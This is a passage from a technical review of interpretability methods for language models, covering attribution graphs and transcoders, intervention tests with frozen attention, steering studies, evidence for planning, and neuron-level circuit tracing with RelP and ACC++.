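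The answer 98 has a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit the 91 that the model gave when the 9 was suppressed. The size path keeps the 9 in the tens place, and with the 6 suppressed, the model appears to add the remaining 9 to itself, which gives 18 and a final digit of 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerology.

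The graph implies that a sum ending in 5 should become less likely, but not which digit should replace the 5, so the rule about adding a digit to itself doesn't follow from it. If the replacement were random, it would be an 8 about one time in nine, so one match is weak evidence for the rule. Reversing a feature also differs from deleting a digit from the problem. Features are never negative in normal operation, so it is unclear what sum a network with a negative "ends in 6" feature should compute.

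The evidence for separate paths is much stronger. Suppressing the digit features damaged one path and left the other mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did the opposite. If the model had used a single mechanism for the whole sum, each change should have disrupted both groups of later features. The researchers also reversed some later features. Reversing the "6 + 9" features spread the answer over a range of 5, and reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider band. They suggest that the wider band may come from a feature for sums near 92, which would still be active.

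### How well graphs predict effects in general

Case studies like this show that a graph can be right, but researchers choose which graphs to study and which parts to test. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also removed every feature from 20 graphs for 18L, one at a time. They first compared each feature's influence score with how much removing it changed the output probabilities. Influence, which counts paths of every length, predicted the change better than direct edges to the output did, which in turn predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The indirect paths in the graphs therefore contain information about the original network.

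The same removals gave the rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing the first feature on the second. Squaring that gives 0.52, so the graph accounts for about half of the variation in how the effects rank. In the three plotted examples, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse.

In these tests, the patched range covered the feature's own layer and the next two. Some of the later features were inside or right after this range, so the change reached them with little processing by the original MLP layers. The correlation covers near and distant pairs together, so it is probably higher than it would be for distant pairs alone.

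A third test compared the local replacement model as a whole with 18L. The researchers made the same change at one position in both networks and measured each network's response as the vector of activations after the change minus those before it. They tried adding a random vector, adding a feature's encoder vector, and altering an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic. Random vectors may point in directions the network barely uses, and encoder vectors point in the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

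One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These two figures fit together. If $c$ is the cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of the replacement model's response divided by the length of the original's, the squared error relative to the original response is

$$\frac{\|\hat{u}-u\|^2}{\|u\|^2} = r^2 - 2rc + 1$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this is exactly 0.4. So the error one layer later could come entirely from an error in direction, with the size of the response about right. A model that always predicted no change would score 1.

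Agreement became much worse over later layers, especially in the size of the response. If the cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 but the replacement model's response were three times too large, the formula would give an error of 5.2, far worse than predicting no change. A graph can therefore be useless for predicting how far a distant feature will move, even when it still shows the direction.

Larger dictionaries gave responses that were slightly worse in direction and considerably worse in size, even though they reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately and have better replacement scores. This may be because a larger dictionary has more room for features that give the right output on typical inputs but have the wrong slope, like the one that memorized a repeated input in Olah's toy network.

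Per-layer transcoders had about the same directional accuracy as cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest versions it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that cross-layer transcoders may do better over several layers because their features can write directly to later layers, so the effect passes through fewer imperfect steps. They mainly suspect the frozen normalization denominators of causing the errors in size.

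All these figures come from tests in which both networks used frozen attention patterns. If 18L's attention patterns had been allowed to change, the two responses would probably have agreed less.

### Results that could not have gone against the graph

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions seem to succeed more often than the measured agreement would suggest. This is partly because a case study is a less demanding test. It usually changes a whole group of features and checks whether others go up or down, whereas the graph gives a number for every feature.

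Some of the checks are also almost impossible to fail. If the patched range extends up to the layer where the target feature reads its input, the MLP outputs are held at values the researcher chose, and the attention patterns are fixed too. Apart from normalization, the change in the target's input is then the change in the source's output multiplied by fixed matrices, and the edge weight in the graph is the same product. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe direct edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed", and as guaranteed to be confirmed when the range ends at the target's layer. Two random vectors would pass the same test, because adding one vector always changes the reading along another by their dot product.

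In the example with A, B and C, the effect on B is therefore automatic, and the test is whether C changes as predicted. The original network doesn't contain B, only an MLP layer that B is supposed to describe. If the reading along B's encoder vector falls and the MLP layer's output then changes as B's decoder vector implies, the graph has made a correct prediction that could have been wrong.

If attention stays frozen during the intervention, the test also can't detect errors that arise because the graph omits changes in attention. In the invented example of an attention head, the marker feature had an edge of zero, although removing it lowered the head's output. With attention frozen, removing the marker changes nothing, which appears to confirm the edge only because the test omits the same effect as the graph.

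Freezing attention in a test is still useful, because the edges are only meant to hold for the recorded attention patterns. If attention is free to change, a mismatch could mean either that an edge is wrong or that the feature also affects attention. Running the test both ways separates these possibilities. The frozen run tests the edges, and the difference between the two runs measures the effect through attention, which the graph leaves out.

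Choosing layers by their results also makes success more likely. For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Suppose an irrelevant group had a 10% chance of producing a convincing effect in any one range. With 15 independent ranges, the chance of at least one convincing effect would be 79%. Neighboring ranges are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a fair control would search over ranges for random groups in the same way.

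The size of the change raises a similar problem. To change the output, the researchers often had to make features negative instead of setting them to zero. For the acronym prompt, reversing the "say A" group had only a minor effect, and they had to multiply it by −5, a change six times as large as removing it. They point out that the "say A" group has one feature, while the "say D" group has six, and that "say A" acts mainly through the "say DA" group. More generally, they suspect that features play the expected roles but capture the mechanism incompletely, so a researcher has to overcompensate. That is plausible given the size of the error terms, but a feature that matters little would also need a large change, so needing one doesn't favor their explanation.

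*DifFRACT*, the study of an image-generation model, took some precautions against such problems. Its researchers kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. For ten of the experiments, annotators labeled images without knowing which ones came from the altered model. The study also compared features chosen from a graph with an equal number chosen because they were active together. This comparison is useful because it measures what the graph adds to a simpler way of finding relevant features. When the aim was to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual color, altering the graph's features destroyed the object less often. The transcoder computed the MLP layer containing the altered feature, and the rest of the image model, including its attention, ran normally.

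*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that tests based on behavior can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output, so a transcoder could pass them even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the original. This is a little unfair to the 2025 work, which compared the networks' internal responses as well as their outputs. In the XOR network, too, the CLT's lookup table was right on all 16 inputs, but deleting one intermediate value was enough to reveal that it worked differently from the original. Still, an intervention can only rule out mechanisms that would have responded differently to it, so a few successful tests on one prompt leave many possible mechanisms.

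### Letting attention respond

Several 2026 studies of steering indicate how much difference frozen attention can make. Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to the residual stream or transforming the stream. The results below don't come from attribution graphs, but they address the same question of how much of an effect remains when attention can't respond.

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found a case where almost nothing remains. They studied looped transformers, which pass the residual stream through the same layers several times. They lightly fine-tuned one of these, the language model Ouro-2.6B, to read sentences about people handing over a letter and answer who holds it after a given number of transfers. They then froze the model's weights and trained a linear layer to alter the residual stream between loops, so that the model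 could follow eight transfers instead of at most four.

They ran the model with and without steering and exchanged the attention patterns of 16 heads between the two runs, leaving each run's content unchanged:

| Content from | Attention patterns from | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| steered run | steered run | 251 |
| unsteered run | steered run | 248 |
| steered run | unsteered run | 0 |
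| unsteered run | unsteered run | 0 |

The third row amounts to a steering test with frozen attention in those heads. A researcher who saw only that result would conclude that steering has no effect on the answer, although it raises the score from 0 to 251. The second row shows that the new attention patterns alone are nearly enough to produce this increase.

In smaller models that Wu and colleagues trained to follow paths through a graph, the result was less extreme. Steering raised accuracy from 39.2% to 99.7%. Restoring the unsteered attention patterns in one layer at the answer position lowered it to 68.1%, so about half of the gain depended on the change in those patterns.

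At the other extreme, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports that freezing all attention scores reduced the effectiveness of steering by only 8.83% across three model families. The steering was used to control whether models refused requests.

This matches the expectation that freezing attention removes more when the model has to find its answer in the prompt, as in the letter task, than when it doesn't, as in a decision to refuse. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports an effect that fits this pattern. When a prompt contained a false answer, a Gemma model tended to copy it. A steering vector at the false answer's position made later layers attend less to that answer and more to the subject of the question, and the output shifted to the true answer the model had memorized. Freezing the attention patterns would test more directly whether the shift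 in attention caused the shift in the output.

The size of the change matters too. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examined steering the queries, the vectors that determine where a position attends. The stronger the steering, the more often attention moved away from the tokens that had mattered most for the task. If strong changes to features have a similar effect, freezing attention hides the most change in attention at the factors of −4, −5 and 10 that researchers use in circuit tracing.

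### A standard of evidence for planning

Hanna and Ameisen applied unusually strict tests to the claim that a language model plans. Earlier studies had trained small networks, called probes, to predict a model's future words from its activations, and treated accurate predictions as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the future words of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning. In their own test, a probe predicted fairly well which animal some models would introduce in the next sentence of a story. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal in under 10% of cases.

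They therefore require a representation of a planned word to meet two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later on.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

A model might represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from outputting "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation probably doesn't cause the model to output "is", and the second condition fails.

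Choosing between "a" and "an" is a natural test of the second condition. The dataset had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features in the Qwen-3 models and also tested how these features affect the article. To check whether the features write in a direction that favors "an", with no intermediate step, they repeated the interventions while freezing all the other features, which left only direct effects. Setting the planning features to zero then did much less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt about as often as it helped.

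This comparison tests the graph's link from "accountant" features to "say an" features, which a simple intervention leaves untested. The effect shrinks when the "say an" features can't respond. The interventions affected almost only the examples that require "an", which fits the idea that planning matters most when the model has to use "an" instead of the more common "a".

A similar comparison can reveal steps that the transcoder missed. In Chinese, a number usually needs a measure word that depends on the noun after it. The graphs often lacked features for specific measure words, so no link was visible between the planned noun and the measure word. Swapping the planning features between sentences still produced the expected measure word in up to 52.2% of cases in the larger models, and about half as often when only direct effects could operate. The difference suggests that the original MLP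 layers contain an intermediate step hidden in the graph's error nodes, although the test used only ten sentences.

Attention was free to change in at least part of the study. Hanna and Ameisen found features that are active near the end of a line in rhyming couplets, and suspected that these make the model attend back to the end of the first line to find the rhyme. Their evidence for this comes entirely from interventions. When they multiplied the features by −5, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. They then identified the five heads that lost the most attention to the first line under this suppression, and redirected only those heads. This also reduced rhyming, but accuracy stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features.

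For the a/an test, the researchers describe adding the change to an MLP layer's output during the model's forward pass, which would also let attention respond. They don't report how the results would differ if attention were frozen, so it is unclear how much of the "accountant" features' effect depends on changes in attention.

The couplets also show that a claim can fail the standard. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another. In the larger models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming, so the features meet the first condition. The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original one and had the steered model complete each. It produced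 the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the changed words had not made that rhyme easier to reach, and there was no strong evidence of backward planning.

They did find some planning over shorter distances. When they amplified a "say night" feature in a simple story, the model sometimes wrote "in the night", and amplifying "dream" led to "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

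## Explaining the original network through its own neurons and heads

Transcoders leave errors, may compute an output differently from the network, and can take thousands of hours of chip time to train. A researcher can avoid these problems by building the graph from the network's own parts. Work from 2026 suggests that graphs of neurons are less vulnerable than they seemed to the usual objection, which is that they would be accurate but unreadable because neurons are polysemantic. They still have some of the same gaps as graphs built from transcoders.

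### Neurons before the down-projection

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used the wrong numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second matrix of an MLP layer, the down-projection, mixes 14,336 neurons into 4,096 output coordinates. Earlier comparisons treated these output coordinates as the neurons. There is no reason to expect a single output coordinate to mean anything, because rotating all the coordinates and undoing the rotation in later matrices would not change the network's predictions. This argument doesn't apply to the neurons before the down-projection, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

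Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence templates, they ranked units by their estimated contribution to this preference, kept the top ones as the circuit and set all the others to their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains. Completeness is the share that remains when they set the circuit's units to their average values instead, so a good circuit has a completeness near zero.

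Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. This second gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each unit's contribution.

### What RelP holds fixed

The usual estimate, integrated gradients, averages a unit's gradient over several points between its value on the prompt and its value on a contrasting prompt. This took 10 backward passes in their tests, and the result can be noisy in deep networks. They switched to RelP, which Jafari and colleagues also developed at about the same time. RelP takes one backward pass through a linearized copy of the network and multiplies the gradient by the unit's activation, or by the difference between its activations on the two prompts.

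Each neuron in Llama reads the residual stream along two directions and multiplies the results:

$$a_i = g_i\,\sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x, \quad u_i = w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it acts as a gate that is nearly closed when $g_i$ is very negative. RelP treats $\sigma(g_i)$ as a constant, along with the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. It therefore freezes everything the local replacement model freezes, plus the gate inside each neuron. A transcoder graph, by contrast, keeps the threshold at which a feature switches off.

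The product of $g_i$ and $u_i$ is still not linear, because doubling the input quadruples the product. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore counts the product's value twice. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the contributions add up to the right total.

Suppose one earlier neuron supplies all of $g_i = 2$ and another supplies all of $u_i = 2$. The gate is 0.881, so the activation is 3.52, and RelP assigns 1.76 to each earlier neuron. But removing either one reduces the activation to 0, a drop twice as large as its share. The shares add up to the activation only because RelP uses a rule to divide the credit between two inputs that were both needed.

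With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching the autoencoder features. The final test ran in the original network, so a flaw in RelP could lead to a poor choice of neurons but could not inflate the score.

This test is narrow. The 200 neurons determine only whether the verb is singular or plural, while the average values of the other neurons preserve whatever all the prompts in a template share, such as the expectation of a verb. All the attention heads keep running too. If a head attends to the subject in both versions of a sentence, average inputs will probably make it do so again, and the test won't show which neurons direct it there. A circuit also needs edges. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, far more than a person can read.

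### Texas neurons and sums ending in 7

To see whether neurons give readable explanations, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total of the five highest logits. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of any one group except "state" changed the top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

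These groups match the ones Anthropic's researchers found with a CLT in a different model, which is good evidence that the intermediate step isn't an artifact of the transcoder. The match is weaker evidence that neurons are easy to interpret, because the explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions.

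Labels are no more reliable for neurons than for features. For each possible final digit of a sum, Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose contribution clearly separated sums ending in that digit from all others. The neuron for sums ending in 7 had an automatically generated description about years in texts on US presidents, so someone reading only the descriptions would not have found it.

### Transcoder features that match a neuron

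If neurons are already good units, transcoders may be relearning many of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this by comparing every feature in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with every neuron in the same layer.

A neuron in these models reads two directions and a feature reads only one, so they first had to find a single direction for each neuron. The product of two numbers satisfies

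$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

When the gate is open and the activation is strongly positive, the neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two directions. When the activation is strongly negative, it responds mainly to their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two units with opposite outputs. A feature matches a neuron if its encoder vector is close to one of these directions and its decoder vector is close to the neuron's output vector. The table uses a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the cutoff for both:

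| Model | Matching features in the dictionary, later half of layers | Among active features, earlier half | Among active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Features that match neurons are a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In 7 of the 13 transcoders, they made up more than half of the active features in the later layers, though this share varies a lot between models.

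A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so about half of a feature's squared length can lie in other directions. Many matches are closer. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 93% of neurons matched a decoder vector from a transcoder with 256,000 features at a cutoff of 0.7, and 86% did at a cutoff of 0.9. In a different transcoder for that layer, the typical matching feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so a transcoder may partly serve to filter out a neuron's weaker and less clear activations.

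This is partly reassuring for a researcher with an attribution graph, because some of the graph's feature nodes correspond to something that exists in the original network. In every transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this way, with a looser cutoff of 0.6, at least 38% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers matched a neuron, compared with at most 33% in the first third.

### Features that match no neuron

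The remaining features are harder to interpret. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, most of these features did not reappear in a second training run, and many stayed close to their random starting directions. But this depends on the kind of transcoder. With JumpReLU, which Anthropic's CLTs use, about 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared in a second run, and only about 13,000 matched a neuron. So most of the reproducible JumpReLU features were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not establish what these features are.

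An experiment on addition also suggests that features without a close match can matter. Feucht and colleagues had traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder for this layer that write to the same directions, and removed them in groups:

| Removed from the layer | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| nothing | 94.3% |
| the 28 neurons | 23.6% |
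| 63 features with a close match | 75.2% |
| 24 features with a weaker match | no noticeable change |
| all 87 features | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 weaker matches are artifacts of training, but the last row doesn't fit this well. Removing the 63 features lowers the result by 19 percentage points and removing all 87 lowers it by 64, so the other 24 make a large difference once the 63 are gone. The two groups may partly substitute for each other.

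Transcoders do better than neurons on some specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to 0%. Probes trained on neurons still detected the phrases very well, so the neurons do carry the information, but individual neurons are almost never readable detectors for it.

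Neurons are also readable over a narrower range of activations than transcoder features. When a language model judged only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the full range. Using neurons therefore avoids structure that the transcoder adds and the original network lacks, but it gives up some readability, especially in early layers.

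### Was the 2025 comparison fair?

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with the features of cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on measures of readability and on graph scores, and both did much better than neurons. To get a sparse set of neurons, the researchers chose one activation threshold and set every neuron below it to zero. For the graph comparison, they picked the threshold at which neurons were about as readable as the features of their smallest transcoders.

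A single threshold selects neurons poorly if activations are larger in some layers than in others. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Qwen 3, the activation required to be among the strongest in a layer grows about tenfold from early to late layers. The residual stream also grows with depth in 18L, so one threshold there may have removed too many early neurons or kept too many late ones. If 18L's neurons are gated like Llama's, the threshold also removed every strongly negative activation.

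Arora and colleagues' more basic complaint is that the 2025 comparison didn't include a graph of all the neurons. Setting neurons to zero creates the errors that the graph scores penalize. A graph of all the neurons would have no error nodes, so its replacement score would always be 1. But that score would be as uninformative as the local replacement model's exact output match. The useful comparison is how many nodes a person has to read after pruning, and how well they can understand them.

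A better neuron baseline narrows the gap but doesn't close it. When Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the strongest neurons separately in each layer and used RelP for the edges, TopK transcoders no longer had higher replacement scores than neurons, although the Gemma Scope transcoders still did. So the 2025 baseline was weaker than it needed to be, but the main 2025 result seems to hold for good dictionaries when a researcher wants few units per token. This result doesn't rule out using neurons for circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the rest of their method also works with neurons and can still give useful insights.

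The grammar results don't overturn the 2025 finding either, since they compare neurons with autoencoders on one narrow task. A direct test would compare CLTs with well-selected neurons on the same model and prompts, computing edges the same way for both.

### Tracing attention through the QK matrix

Neuron graphs with RelP still take attention patterns as given. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, which explains these patterns from a single run of the original network, without any trained features.

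ACC++ starts from the singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix, which splits the attention score into a sum over pairs of directions:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_m \beta_m\,(x_t\cdot q_m)(k_m\cdot x_s)$$

Each term multiplies what the attending position contains along $q_m$ by what the attended position contains along $k_m$, with a fixed strength $\beta_m$. The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so each term splits further into one part for each component that wrote along the direction. Franco and colleagues call one component's output along one direction a candidate signal.

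There are far too many candidates to read, so ACC++ looks for a small set that the head needed. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, removes the one with the largest effect, recomputes the weight, and repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the trace. ACC++ then repeats the process for the earlier heads that wrote these signals.

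Suppose a head gives one position a score of 2 and another a score of 0, so the first has a weight of 0.88. Three signals supply 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 of the score, and the threshold for the weight is 0.6. Removing the largest signal lowers the weight to 0.69, and removing the next lowers it to 0.55, which is below the threshold, so the trace contains these two. A signal that added 3 to both scores would not appear because it would not change the weight, whereas in QK attribution with learned features a researcher has to notice such terms by comparing positions. The third signal also contributes to the score, and the trace omits it only because of where the threshold is.

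Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ mainly on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For Gemma-2 2B, the average trace had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for an earlier version of the method. A language model then wrote a description of each signal, and another step tested whether the description fit strongly activating text better than random text. Descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, and the pass rate was lowest for the largest of the three models, so it may be even lower for today's larger models.

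The traces can reveal differences that a frozen graph would miss. In GPT-2 Small, the same late head copies the right name whether it comes first or second in the sentence, but finds it in different ways. Four earlier heads mark the name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, while the signals are about more general features of the sentence's structure when it comes first. With attention frozen, the graphs for both cases could simply have an edge from the name to the answer.

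ACC++ has the opposite gap in its treatment of MLP layers. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, MLP 17 in Gemma-2 2B writes a signal at the last word that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas". The head then brings information about "Austin" to the end of the prompt. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so the explanation stops at MLP 17 much as it would at an error node. The edges also represent effects on attention, not the content a head copies, so they explain why the head attended to "Dallas" but not how "Austin" came to be available there, the step where one would expect to find Texas.

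The two approaches could be combined. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so the same decomposition could identify the neurons that wrote a signal. Explaining why those neurons were active would still require RelP or a similar method.

### Which losses remain without a replacement

| | Transcoder graph | Neuron graph with RelP | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output that no unit explains | goes into error nodes | none before pruning | MLP layers stay whole |
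| Units that the network doesn't have | possible | none | none |
| Why heads attend where they do | missing | missing | traced head by head |
| Nonlinear steps inside MLP layers | approximated by learned features | gates frozen | not traced |

Substituting learned features for the network's own neurons introduces reconstruction errors, features that skip layers, and memorization of inputs that the original network handles in the ordinary way. These problems disappear when the explanation uses the network's own neurons as its units.

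The missing effects on attention and normalization come from a different source, the requirement that the edges into a node add up on a single prompt. They can add up only if something stays fixed or a rule divides the credit for joint effects. A neuron that only directs attention gets an edge of zero in a RelP graph, just as a transcoder feature would. ACC++ avoids this for attention by measuring what happens when a signal is removed, but the result is a set of signals that depends on a threshold, without shares that add up to the whole.

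Suppression is as hard to see in a neuron graph as in a transcoder graph. If an earlier neuron closes another neuron's gate, the second neuron's activation is close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to the earlier neuron.
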